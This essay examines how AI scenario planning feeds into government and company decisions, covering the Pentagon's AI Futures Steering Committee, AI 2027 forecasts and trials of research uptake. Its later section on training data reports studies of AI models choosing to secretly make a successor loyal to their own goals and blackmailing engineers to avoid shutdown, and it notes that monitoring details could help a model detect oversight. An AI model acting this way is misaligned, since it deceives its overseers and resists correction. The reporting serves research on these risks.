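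Companies and government have also rehearsed their response to AI incidents together. In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency brought more than 50 AI experts from agencies and companies to a Microsoft building in Virginia, where they spent four hours responding to a simulated security incident. According to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*, the exercise supported work on a playbook for coordinating responses to such incidents. The organisers had therefore decided how the lessons would be used, unlike the organisers of most exercises on advanced AI. A company would still have to adopt the playbook before the exercise changed how it responds.

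AI companies link possible dangers to decisions about releasing models mainly through their published safety frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, starts from accounts of how AI could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It then defines two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying a model that reaches "High", and also during development if the model reaches "Critical".

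At least one such framework has affected a release, a more concrete result than most of the government exercises produced. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and stricter limits on its use, under its Responsible Scaling Policy. After testing the model, the company could no longer rule out that it could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, though it had not established that it could. Anthropic had specified both the danger and the response in advance.

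Whether this counts as uptake of scenarios depends on how strictly "scenario" is defined. The threat models behind these frameworks each trace a path to one kind of disaster, so they don't test a choice against several futures. Anthropic's decision followed tests of a particular model, and no public evidence connects it to a scenario exercise.

The set action is also not entirely fixed, because a company judges for itself whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, and it can rewrite the framework. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI clearly anticipated a race and planned to respond by permitting itself more risk, under certain conditions.

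Companies have also made larger changes. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had paused development because of safety concerns and resumed after adding new safeguards. The concerns might have come from a test, an incident or a scenario exercise. No public document shows such an exercise changing a threshold, a release or a budget at any of these companies, though internal records might show several cases.

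### The Pentagon's committee on future AI

Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 orders the Secretary of Defense, whose department the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. President Trump signed the act on 18 December 2025, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law* (2025). Senator Mike Rounds had proposed a similar body, the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee, in a bill he introduced in July 2025.

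AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the text of the law. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee. The other named members include the second-most-senior officers of the armed services, the department's chief AI officer, and the under secretaries for buying equipment, research, intelligence and the budget. The under secretary for policy isn't on the list, although that official normally has to approve new autonomous weapons. The Secretary can add representatives.

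The committee has to do the following:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that approach or reach AGI
- analyse where AI is heading over several time horizons, and what adversaries might do with it
- assess how advanced AI would affect military commanders, including whether people could override it
- develop a strategy that covers money, staff and infrastructure, with measurable goals to support budget decisions
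- propose defences against adversaries' use of advanced AI.

As written, this is closer to embedded foresight than almost any other public work on advanced AI, because the committee's members, including the budget chief, would have to carry out whatever they recommend. But the section doesn't require scenarios. It refers to a "forecasted trajectory" for AI and "possible" trajectories for adversaries. The committee could therefore comply with a single forecast of AI progress, without considering how its policy would fare if that forecast were wrong. Lawfare notes that the law doesn't define AGI, so the committee also has to decide what it is preparing for.

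| Date | What the law requires | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | The Secretary sets up the committee | No sign by 30 June 2026 that this had happened |
| At least every three months | The committee meets | No record of a meeting by 30 June 2026 |
| 31 January 2027 | The Deputy Secretary reports to Congress and publishes the unclassified part | Not yet due |
| 31 December 2027 | The committee's mandate ends | Not yet due |

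The entries for June come from *The NDAA*, an analysis by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) for the Institute for Law & AI. They point out that the department doesn't have to announce the committee's creation or its meetings, so the silence isn't necessarily a bad sign. No later official record of its work appears to be public as of early December 2026, though the committee may have met several times.

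Two officials with seats on the committee gave Congress written statements on 14 May, six weeks after the deadline for setting it up. Cameron Stanley, the chief AI officer, described the department's AI strategy, drones and plans for data centres, but didn't mention the committee (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*). The omission is weak evidence, because officials use such statements to advertise finished work. Emil Michael, who leads the research and engineering office, wrote that its job is "not to produce white papers" (Michael (2026), in *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael*). A report is the only document the law requires from the committee, though Michael's remark wasn't about the committee.

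Basumallik and colleagues think the committee could force the department to prepare for advanced AI, or could become a formality. It has no staff or budget. It might meet only three or four times before the report is due, and busy members could send subordinates, who would satisfy Congress but put off the difficult disagreements. Sending subordinates would also forfeit the committee's main advantage over a think tank, which is its members' seniority. The committee continues for eleven months after its report and could use that time to put its findings into practice, but the law doesn't require it to produce anything more. By contrast, another section of the same act, on assessing the AI models the department already uses, requires officials to brief Congress within 30 days of each major milestone.

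Timing is another problem, because the department released its AI strategy in January 2026, before the deadline for setting up the committee. Basumallik and colleagues quote the strategy's claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The risk of imperfect alignment is that an AI system doesn't do what its users intend. Unlike the British flood team, the committee would have to persuade the department to revise a strategy it has just adopted.

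Some members of Congress have tried to keep the committee's work going. In March 2026, Senator Jim Banks asked the department for a staff briefing within 60 days. In his letter, included in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), he suggests that the committee consider how well the department can predict what Chinese models will do before they are released, and whether AI that improves AI research could give one country a lasting lead. He also asks that the answers directly inform the department's strategy, investments and tactics, which would count as uptake if it happened. Whether the briefing took place isn't public.

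A separate White House task force on AI could make the committee's influence harder to trace, because both bodies could plausibly claim credit if the department changes its AI policy next spring. The task force first met in October 2026, and Emil Michael leads its work on getting AI companies to warn the government about breaches and other problems, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The White House set it up for 120 days, so it should finish within a few weeks of the committee's report.

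### What secrecy protects and what it hides

There are good reasons to keep some of this work private. Banks wants to know how the United States could detect a secret Chinese data centre, for example from its use of power, cooling and chips. The committee needs classified intelligence to answer that properly, and publishing the answer would tell China what to hide. A company that worked out how its own agents might escape would have similar reasons not to publish.

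Privacy probably also makes people franker. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) describes three days of discussions and exercises under the Chatham House Rule, with participants from government, labour groups, faith communities and AI companies. One exercise used a scenario in which AI can replace every job by 2030. Participants arrived with ideas about retraining and unemployment insurance, and left asking what human participation in the economy is for. Executives might hesitate to raise that question in public. But Fathom organised the event, and it reports only that participants framed the problem differently, not that they changed any decisions. Nobody seems to have run the same exercise both publicly and privately to measure how much franker people are in private.

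When scenarios stay internal, outsiders can't point out mistakes in them. AI 2027 published its assumptions, so critics could test them. If executives are rehearsing for the wrong catastrophe, as British officials did before Covid-19, no outsider can warn them. Outsiders also can't check whether a company acts on the lessons of its exercises. Checking this for Exercise Cygnus took a public inquiry with access to the government's records.

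Outsiders can learn of a problem late. In August 2026, Senator Jim Banks wrote to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, about oversight of unreleased models. According to his office's *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026), several days passed before anyone identified an OpenAI model as responsible for the access to Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models inadvertently accessed other organisations' systems. A senator reading those reports couldn't tell whether either company had foreseen such an incident or, if so, whether it had done anything about it.

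Companies choose what they disclose. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* notes that Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" among the major risks in its share offering prospectus. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from later investor lawsuits, so the entry shows that Anthropic anticipated the danger, but not how it would respond.

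As a compromise, the defence act requires the Deputy Secretary to publish the unclassified part of the committee's report but allows the rest to go in a classified annex. Officials will decide how much goes into the annex. But budget requests are largely public, and a request that cited the committee's findings would be evidence of their use even if the analysis behind them stayed secret.

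## Why are AI scenarios harder to turn into decisions than other scenarios?

Outside authors who write scenarios about advanced AI usually can't name anyone who controls the events they describe, whereas the Pentagon's committee knows whose strategy and budget its report is for. Their scenarios also go out of date within months, and readers who disagree about when AGI will arrive may reject the rest. AI companies hold many of the facts that would narrow these disagreements, and publishing a scenario can change what happens next. Climate, pandemic and defence planners face most of these problems too, but usually in a milder form.

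### Nobody owns the whole decision

To build scenarios for European policymakers, the Centre for Future Generations listed 25 factors that might shape advanced AI and narrowed them to nine. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 possible combinations of answers. It discarded the inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant combinations and grouped the rest. Here are four of the nine questions, with the people who could settle them.

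| Question | Who could settle it |
|---|---|
| Can safeguards on closed models prevent large-scale misuse? | The companies that build the models, and their regulators |
| Can anyone download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations? | Any one company able to train such a model |
| Have the US and China both launched huge projects to beat each other to a decisive advantage in AI? | Two governments |
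| Have at least 20 countries, including the US, the EU and China, agreed binding limits on AI development? | All of those governments together |

A European official could influence the safeguards through regulation or refuse to sign the agreement, but can't bring about any of these outcomes alone. Downloadable models are especially difficult, because one company can release the kind of model that all the others have agreed to keep private.

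Climate negotiators have much the same problem with emissions, but some of the decisions in a climate scenario can be made by a single body. Defra could strengthen flood defences whatever other countries emitted. Similarly, a health ministry can stock protective equipment without being able to stop the next virus, and a defence ministry can plan its response to an attack it can't prevent. Authors can divide up an AI scenario in the same way. A bank regulator can't control when a company trains a dangerous model, but it can decide how banks should operate if a cyberattack takes down their networks.

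The team behind AI 2027 has moved towards addressing particular decision owners. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for regulating AI in the United States, and on 30 September Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee that covers disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. The team also changed its forecasting model to estimate how much AI progress would slow under limits on computing power.

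Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend this kind of forecast in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND. They argue that an official learns little from a 20% chance of some event without an estimate of how much a given policy would change it. They address their eight recommendations to the US government, research funders, academics, AI companies and forecasting platforms, so even a review written for decision makers has no single decision owner.

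### Dates that moved within a year

In AI 2027, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The authors chose 2027 as their most likely year but weren't confident in it. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance, were later than 2027 from the start and kept changing. The figures below come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Both use AGI to mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

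| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, when AI 2027 came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In August 2026 their forecasts became slightly earlier again. These are modest changes for people who were already very uncertain. But an official who had read "2027" as a promise would feel misled, as Sriram Krishnan reportedly did, and newspapers encouraged that reading. The AI Futures Project says that *The Guardian* and others compared the team's old most likely year with newer forecasts of a different kind, which made the change look bigger than it was.

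The AI Futures Project has also checked the scenario against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The best score on a well-known coding test was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%, though OpenAI's annualised revenue slightly beat the prediction, at about $20 billion. At 65% of the pace, the leap to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

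A political prediction went more seriously wrong. In the scenario, the Chinese government brings its AI companies together in mid-2026 and makes computing power a high priority. The authors now think this probably hasn't happened. A government that had relied on this prediction would have prepared for a centralised rival that doesn't seem to exist, which could be a worse mistake than preparing a year too early.

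Forecasts of slow progress have proved less accurate. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) assumed in the "Plateau" scenario of *Advanced AI* that AI would run short of good training data, agents would keep failing at long tasks and investors would lose interest. In that scenario, progress would have flattened further by late 2026 and talk of an AI arms race would have mostly faded.

They were right that coding agents would be routine by the middle of the year, but progress didn't flatten. The AI Futures Project reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Kokotajlo estimated that the length of coding tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, on software engineering, puts the chance that AI fully automates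 AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, almost double the author's earlier figure.

The Plateau was one of five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, which never presented it as a prediction. Officials need at least one scenario in which AI disappoints. But anyone who uses the set now has to spend part of the session on a version of 2026 that didn't happen. The team began in August 2024, stopped adding new developments in April 2025 and published in July. One of its original 25 factors was the result of the US presidential election, which voters settled three months into the project.

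Plans in other fields also age, but usually more slowly. Sir Michael Pitt could still draw on Future Flooding three years after it was published, because flood risk changes gradually. By contrast, four companies released major new AI models within 25 days while Sarma and colleagues were writing.

The best remedy is to attach a scenario's advice to events as well as dates. Sarma and colleagues suggest that once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or automates more than half of AI research, governments should rethink any plan that assumes slow progress. Officials can then act when the event happens, whether that is in 2027 or 2032. The events need careful wording, because AI can already often finish very large software tasks if the results are easy to check, and officials would have to decide whether those count.

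### Arguing about the date

A reader who thinks AGI is decades away can dismiss AI 2027 because of the year in its title alone. But much of the story would matter just as much in 2040, including the question of who should control a superintelligent system.

Readers can easily disagree about when advanced AI will arrive, because expert forecasts vary widely. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues found that prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s. The latest large survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023, gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of work. Employers would need time to adopt the machines, but 69 years seems too long for adoption, so part of the gap probably comes from how respondents understood the questions. Wording alone can shift these estimates by ten to fifteen years.

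Better definitions would remove only some of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that people who have similar training, work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. They disagree about whether current methods can produce AGI, how quickly the economy would change and how fast AI could then improve. Even Kokotajlo and Lifland, who wrote AI 2027 together, had median forecasts three years apart when they published it.

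Sarma and colleagues therefore advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around a single date. Planners should choose plausible futures that would have large consequences and for which preparation is inadequate. Defence planners already do this when they prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

This is good advice for preparation that takes little effort. An official who gives AGI by 2030 only a 5% chance can still write a plan for the first week. But it helps less with drastic choices, such as halting the development of a new model or moving half of an education budget, because a 5% chance and a 50% chance may justify different decisions. Sarma and colleagues partly address this by matching each policy to the evidence it needs. Workforce policy, for example, can respond to job losses as they appear. But colleges can take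 years to set up new courses, so waiting for job losses works much better if the change is gradual than if it is sudden.

People planning for AGI have no past cases to consult. Pandemic and defence planners also argue about timing and severity, but hardly anyone doubts that pandemics and wars happen. Climate scientists disagree about how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause, but have decades of measurements to narrow the range.

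### Facts that companies hold

Some of this disagreement would shrink if AI companies published more. One of the most useful warnings of very rapid progress would be a reliable measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The companies are best placed to produce it, but Sarma and colleagues note that competition and worries about regulation and reputation may discourage companies from doing so. Defence planners also have secretive rivals, but can use intelligence agencies to investigate them.

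The AI Futures Project has to work with what the companies release. Its simplest forecast uses "uplift", which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. The forecasters assume that the extra speed, uplift minus one, doubles at regular intervals. They calculate when uplift will reach about 20, the level at which a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

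Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and the doubling time at five months. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table applies the same doubling time to other estimates of current uplift.

| Source of the estimate | Current uplift | Months until uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| METR, a research group that tests AI models, low estimate | 1.04 | 44 |
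| METR, high estimate | 1.2 | 33 |
| Kokotajlo's median | 2 | 21 |
| Anthropic's survey of its staff, April 2026 | 4 | 13 |

The forecast depends heavily on how much one trusts Anthropic's staff. They know the work well, but they are rating their own employer's product, and the AI Futures Project thinks they probably overestimate the benefit. METR thinks its figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to join the study.

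Forecasters also have interests that may bias their predictions. Someone known for predicting that AGI will arrive soon has a reputation to protect, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously chosen figures that confirmed their existing views. A company that needs investors has a reason to sound optimistic about its technology. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives this about a 6% chance, but credits the company for making predictions at all.

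The RAND review has a smaller problem of the same kind. Models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of it, while RAND's researchers directed and checked the work. The researchers noticed no consistent bias in the models' errors. Still, using these models is awkward because the report calls for forecasters to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

Sarma and colleagues recommend more testing outside the companies, with questions that developers haven't seen, and a standard way for companies to measure how much of their research is done by AI. Both would help, though the second still depends on companies sharing the results. Until companies share them, authors can at least show how much a scenario changes when a disputed figure changes.

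### When a scenario changes what happens

A published scenario can change the behaviour it describes, an effect called reflexivity. For example, investors may have sold shares because of Citrini's scenario. A government that reads about a race to superintelligence may decide to speed up its own AI development. SE Gyges thinks AI 2027 had this effect in Washington, although Vance favoured racing before it came out.

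A scenario might also prompt a government to prevent the disaster, and the forecast would then look wrong even though the scenario had helped. Another problem is that an adversary could use a scenario to find a country's weaknesses. RAND's report on its rogue AI games lists capabilities that players thought the United States needed, which gives a foreign planner some idea of what is missing. The harm is probably small because the list is general, but a detailed account of how to shut down a particular power grid would be more dangerous.

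Defence and pandemic planners also have to think about who else is reading, and they can keep the most sensitive details classified. Climate researchers account for prevention well by describing several pathways that depend partly on what governments do, so a government that cuts emissions doesn't prove the researchers wrong.

The AI Futures Project adopted a similar approach in August 2026, when it announced that its forecasts would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, it hadn't been clear whether the forecasts allowed for a government slowdown, and some of the forecasters had assumed there wouldn't be one. The new rule is useful to legislators, who can treat the forecast as a picture of what may happen without a new law. But if Congress does slow AI down, nobody will be able to check whether the forecast was right.

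Encouraging a race is harder to avoid, because an author can't control which part of a story a reader remembers. It would probably help to describe a cooperative route in as much detail as the race. The AI 2027 team tried something like this in *AI 2040*, its plan for delaying superintelligence.

### Stories that end up as training data

Publishing an AI scenario may affect how AI behaves, a form of reflexivity with no real counterpart in other fields. A flood scenario, for example, doesn't affect the rain. AI companies train their models on huge amounts of internet text, which includes stories about AI deceiving people and seizing power. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a possible result called "self-fulfilling misalignment", in which models learn from such text how AI is expected to behave, and then behave that way.

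*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four versions of a small language model from scratch. Each learned from about 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The first version used ordinary web text, and the second used web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two used ordinary text plus computer-written documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

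The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions with two possible answers, one of them misaligned. Another AI model, Claude, had written the questions from texts on AI safety, including AI 2027. In the question based on AI 2027, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The researchers had generated training documents about similar situations for 2,671 questions. They generated none for the other 1,503, so that they could see whether any effect spread.

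| Training text | Misaligned answers, questions with matching documents | Misaligned answers, separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Training a model on text about AI seems to affect its answers, but the evidence that frightening stories do harm is weaker than the evidence that encouraging ones help. Adding bad examples raised misaligned answers from 45% to 51% on the questions they matched and had no effect on the others. Random guessing would give 50%, so the change may not mean much. Removing discussion of AI made a bigger difference, but the filter took out about 9% of the documents in the main stage of training, including neutral ones, so the improvement can't be credited to removing the frightening stories alone.

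The researchers also gave all four models the kind of further training that companies use to make models helpful and safe. Afterwards, the model trained with added bad examples gave fewer misaligned answers than the one trained on ordinary text. Some harm did last in other versions, which were given the bad examples only late in their initial training. The benefit of good examples was more consistent. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

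These were small models choosing between two written answers, and the researchers couldn't afford to train each version more than once. They also didn't compare a model trained on AI 2027 with one that wasn't. The added stories came to more than 5 billion tokens, thousands of times the length of a single scenario, so one publication is unlikely to have much effect, though thousands of articles and posts retelling it might have more.

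Anthropic found a related pattern in its own, much more capable models, some of which had blackmailed fictional engineers in tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think the models most likely learned what to expect of AI from science fiction. One sign of this was that Claude behaved worse when the AI in the test had a different name, as if it were playing a character from a story. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories of admirable AI, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, so the models hadn't just memorised the right answer. But the experiment is stronger evidence that this training reduces blackmail than that science fiction caused it, because the researchers added good stories without removing the bad ones.

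Neither study gives authors much reason to withhold a scenario about dangerous AI. Companies choose what their models learn from, and adding good examples seems to work better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues think it may still be worth filtering out detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because these could help a model work out when someone is watching. A scenario author could leave out such details without losing much of the story.

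## Which route suits which purpose, and how could its effect be tested?

Foresight meant to warn the public about AI needs different readers from foresight meant to change a ministry's next budget. Da Costa and colleagues, who described the bottleneck between long foresight reports and policymakers with narrow questions, listed six functions that foresight can serve in policymaking. The last column of the table is a judgment based on how foresight has fared in governments and companies, and is not part of their scheme.

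| Function | What it involves | Better route |
|---|---|---|
| Informing policy | Giving officials new knowledge about coming changes and possible responses | Publication, plus a briefing for the officials concerned |
| Facilitating implementation | Building shared understanding and contacts among the people who will carry out a policy | Embedding |
| Participation | Giving citizens and outside groups a part in policymaking | An open process, published in full |
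| Supporting policy definition | Turning general findings into specific options | Embedding |
| Reconfiguring the policy system | Changing institutions so that they cope better with long-term problems | Publication, then embedding |
| Symbolic | Showing the public that policy has a rational basis | Publication |

These functions can conflict, most obviously when a team wants both public participation and specific options. Campaigners will want every option discussed, but a minister won't discuss cutting a popular programme in front of them. Officials tend to stick to safe generalities when meetings are open to everyone, but the public has less reason to trust the result if it is excluded.

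Trying to reconfigure a department can also make it harder to inform its officials. A team that tells officials their department is badly organised may lose the access it needs to get its findings into their next strategy. The British flood team made no recommendations, which probably helped it keep that access.

A project can easily end up serving only the symbolic function, and it is probably heading that way if the launch is the only fixed date in its plan.

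### The case for each route

Authors don't need anyone's permission to publish. An AI company is unlikely to commission a public story in which an AI company loses control of its model, and a ministry that has just adopted a strategy has little reason to pay for one in which the strategy fails. Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes, as critics of AI 2027 did. It can also reach people the authors couldn't have invited to a workshop. This matters a great deal for advanced AI because the officials who have to decide in a crisis may not be in office yet.

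The AI 2027 team chose this route deliberately. In replies to readers of its blog, the AI Futures Project ranked being correct first, explaining its ideas to a wide audience second, and reaching specific powerful groups "maybe third priority". When a reader asked where people should send their policy proposals, it replied that they should typically publish them. This strategy makes sense if the main obstacle is that most people haven't heard the argument, but less so if officials have heard it and don't know what practical steps to take.

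The best argument for embedding is timing. According to *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers*, a systematic review, policymakers often have only weeks or months to push for an action, while academic research typically takes years. An embedded team knows the deadline and can leave out anything irrelevant to the decision. It can also use confidential budgets and intelligence, and the decision owner can rule out impossible options before anyone spends a month analysing them.

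Embedded teams give up some independence. A client who picks the question can avoid the scenario they least want to discuss, and outsiders may never find out.

Publication is therefore the better choice when a foresight team can't name the decision maker, or when the likely decision maker would rather not hear the conclusion. An embedded workshop is better when the team knows who will decide, what they will decide and when. If any of these is unknown, the workshop achieves no more than a seminar, which would cost less.

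### Experiments with research findings

No published experiment appears to have compared scenario reports with scenario workshops by randomly assigning them to teams facing real decisions. The closest experiments tested ways of getting research findings to officials.

*A randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of knowledge translation and exchange* (Dobbins, Hanna and colleagues, 2009) compared three routes in Canada. The trial randomly assigned 108 public health departments to three groups of 36, all with access to the same seven research reviews on promoting healthy weight in children. The first group had only a website. The second also received seven weekly emails, each linking to one review. The third had the website, the emails and a "knowledge broker", an adviser who contacted departments at least monthly, offered a visit and ran regional workshops.

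The broker was the closest of the three to embedded foresight, but did no better overall than the website. The groups didn't differ significantly in how much staff said research had influenced a recent decision. Dobbins and colleagues also counted how many of eleven well-supported policies and practices each department had in place, and only the email group improved on that count. But the email group started lower, rising from an estimated 5.5 to 6.9 while the website group fell from 6.5 to 6.2, so some of the gain may be regression to the mean.

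The trial wasn't a very strong test of close contact, because one full-time broker served 30 departments and about three in ten departments took little or no part. Brokering seemed to help departments that placed less value on research, while the emails worked best in departments that already valued it. If that holds elsewhere, a short, relevant document may be enough for officials who want foresight, and only sceptics would need a visit.

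*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of a single meeting on 1,818 Brazilian mayors who were attending a convention in 2016. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter explained what earlier experiments had found and gave the mayors a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders.

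In the comparison group, 32% did. Attending the session raised that share by an estimated 10 percentage points. Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, so inviting mayors raised the share by about 4 points on average. The estimate for attending has a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 21 points, and the result just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

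Even so, this is unusually good evidence that telling a leader something can change what a government does. Hjort and colleagues found a similar increase when they used only the answers of tax officials, who had less reason than the mayors to please the researchers. They found no increase in the use of another tax policy that the session hadn't recommended.

It is less clear what persuaded the mayors. Some may just have learned that reminder letters exist, and a plain recommendation without any research might have worked as well. The experiment also can't show whether the talk or the printed summary mattered more, because mayors who attended got both. Invited mayors who stayed away later received an emailed link to the summary. Relatively few of them clicked on it, but mayors who stayed away were probably less interested to begin with.

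A reminder letter is also about the easiest policy a mayor could adopt, because it is cheap and uncontroversial and the presenter could put a figure on its benefit (about 12% more tax revenue). A scenario about 2030 has no such figure, so foresight would probably change fewer decisions than this session did.

### Taking part wasn't enough

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 experiments that the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that started inside the British government, had run with 30 American cities. The experiments tested small changes to letters and emails, such as a clearer notice about an unpaid fine. The cities were much more closely involved in this research, which was thoroughly embedded by the standards of most foresight. City staff helped choose the problem and design the wording, and lawyers and communications teams approved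 it in advance.

The cities adopted the new wording after only 20 of the 73 experiments, or 27%. The strength of the results made little difference. They adopted 30% of the changes that had a statistically significant benefit and 25% of those that had no benefit.

Adoption depended on whether the city had already been sending that letter or email before the experiment. Cities adopted the new wording in 14 of 21 cases (67%) where they had, but in only 6 of 52 (12%) where the experiment had introduced a new message. In the other 46, they stopped sending anything. Researchers and practitioners who predicted the results had expected a gap of 11 percentage points, not 55.

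Nobody assigned cities to existing or new messages at random, so something else could explain part of the gap. But the gap didn't shrink when the researchers compared experiments within the same city or accounted for the subject and the size of the effect. Good results also seemed to affect adoption more when the message already existed. Among the 21 existing messages, adoption was 90% after a statistically significant result and 45% otherwise.

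DellaVigna and colleagues then asked city officials what would help them adopt successful changes. The officials ranked greater priority from their leaders highest, and stronger evidence and reminders lowest.

An organiser of foresight workshops should probably worry less about the quality of the discussion and more about how its results are used. Before the first session, the team could identify an existing budget line, contract or plan that somebody will revise anyway. A suggestion to add a clause to next year's standard AI contract is much more likely to be adopted than a suggestion to create a new office. The drawback is that this approach favours changes to existing documents, while advanced AI may also require some new offices.

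Encouraging evidence also comes from a randomised trial in the US Congress, reported in *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021). The trial tested a programme that brings researchers and legislators' offices together. A later article on the programme, *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*, reports that it affected how legislators used research evidence in legislation. This outcome is closer to a decision than participants' satisfaction is, though a bill can cite research that did not change its content.

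### Open scenarios, closed options

A team can use both routes in one project by writing the scenarios in public and then working on the options in private. This eases the conflict between participation and policy definition, because outsiders help decide which futures deserve attention and ministers can still discuss unpopular choices freely.

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a publicly available report from the UK Government Office for Science, updates the office's earlier AI scenarios and describes five possible futures. It leaves out any response by the UK government so that a department can add its own policy and see how it performs. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* lists some of the advice to departments, such as asking how a team would meet its objectives in each scenario.

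Suppose a health department is about to sign a five-year contract for an AI system that reads medical scans, and critics have already had a chance to challenge the scenarios it will use to test that decision. Its officials can now spend an afternoon in a closed workshop discussing whether the contract would still make sense if AI improved very quickly, the supplier failed or a cyberattack took the system down. They might choose a two-year contract with an option to renew instead. Afterwards, the department can publish its decision and the scenarios it used without revealing its negotiating position.

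If the closed session comes a year after publication, somebody should first write a page on what has changed.

The closed session could also use "scenario scrutiny", which the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends. Participants start with one proposal, rather than several futures, and try to write a plausible story in which it makes things better. They keep asking what happens next and whether each person in the story is acting on their own incentives.

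In the curriculum example, the government funds short courses in AI tools in January, but colleges need until September to hire teachers and write the lessons. By then employers have moved to newer tools, but the colleges keep teaching the old ones because the government pays them for each student who enrols. Even this short story reveals a problem with how the government pays colleges, which a general debate about "reskilling" could easily miss.

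The AI Futures Project reports that writing a scenario changed one of its own proposals. In the story, the United States and China agree to pause AI development before AI becomes a superhuman programmer. While writing it, the project's members realised that each country would need a way to check on the other, and that much of the technology for this didn't exist. They added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, and gave that work a higher priority in their real recommendations. This is a clear case of a scenario changing a plan, but the scenario's own writers made the change, not a government.

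Passing the test doesn't prove that a policy is good, because a skilled writer can make almost any policy succeed in one scenario. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that people may also become too attached to a future they have described in detail, and recommends writing several. One reader of its blog noted that a scenario can rest on an unstated assumption that somebody has the authority to pause a project or enforce an agreement. The decision owner should therefore be present to say what they could actually order.

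### A fair test of a report against a workshop

An experiment could compare the two routes directly. It would need government or company teams that each have a decision to make within about six months, such as whether to sign an AI contract or how to spend a training budget.

1. Each team agrees to accept either route and sets aside a date for a workshop.
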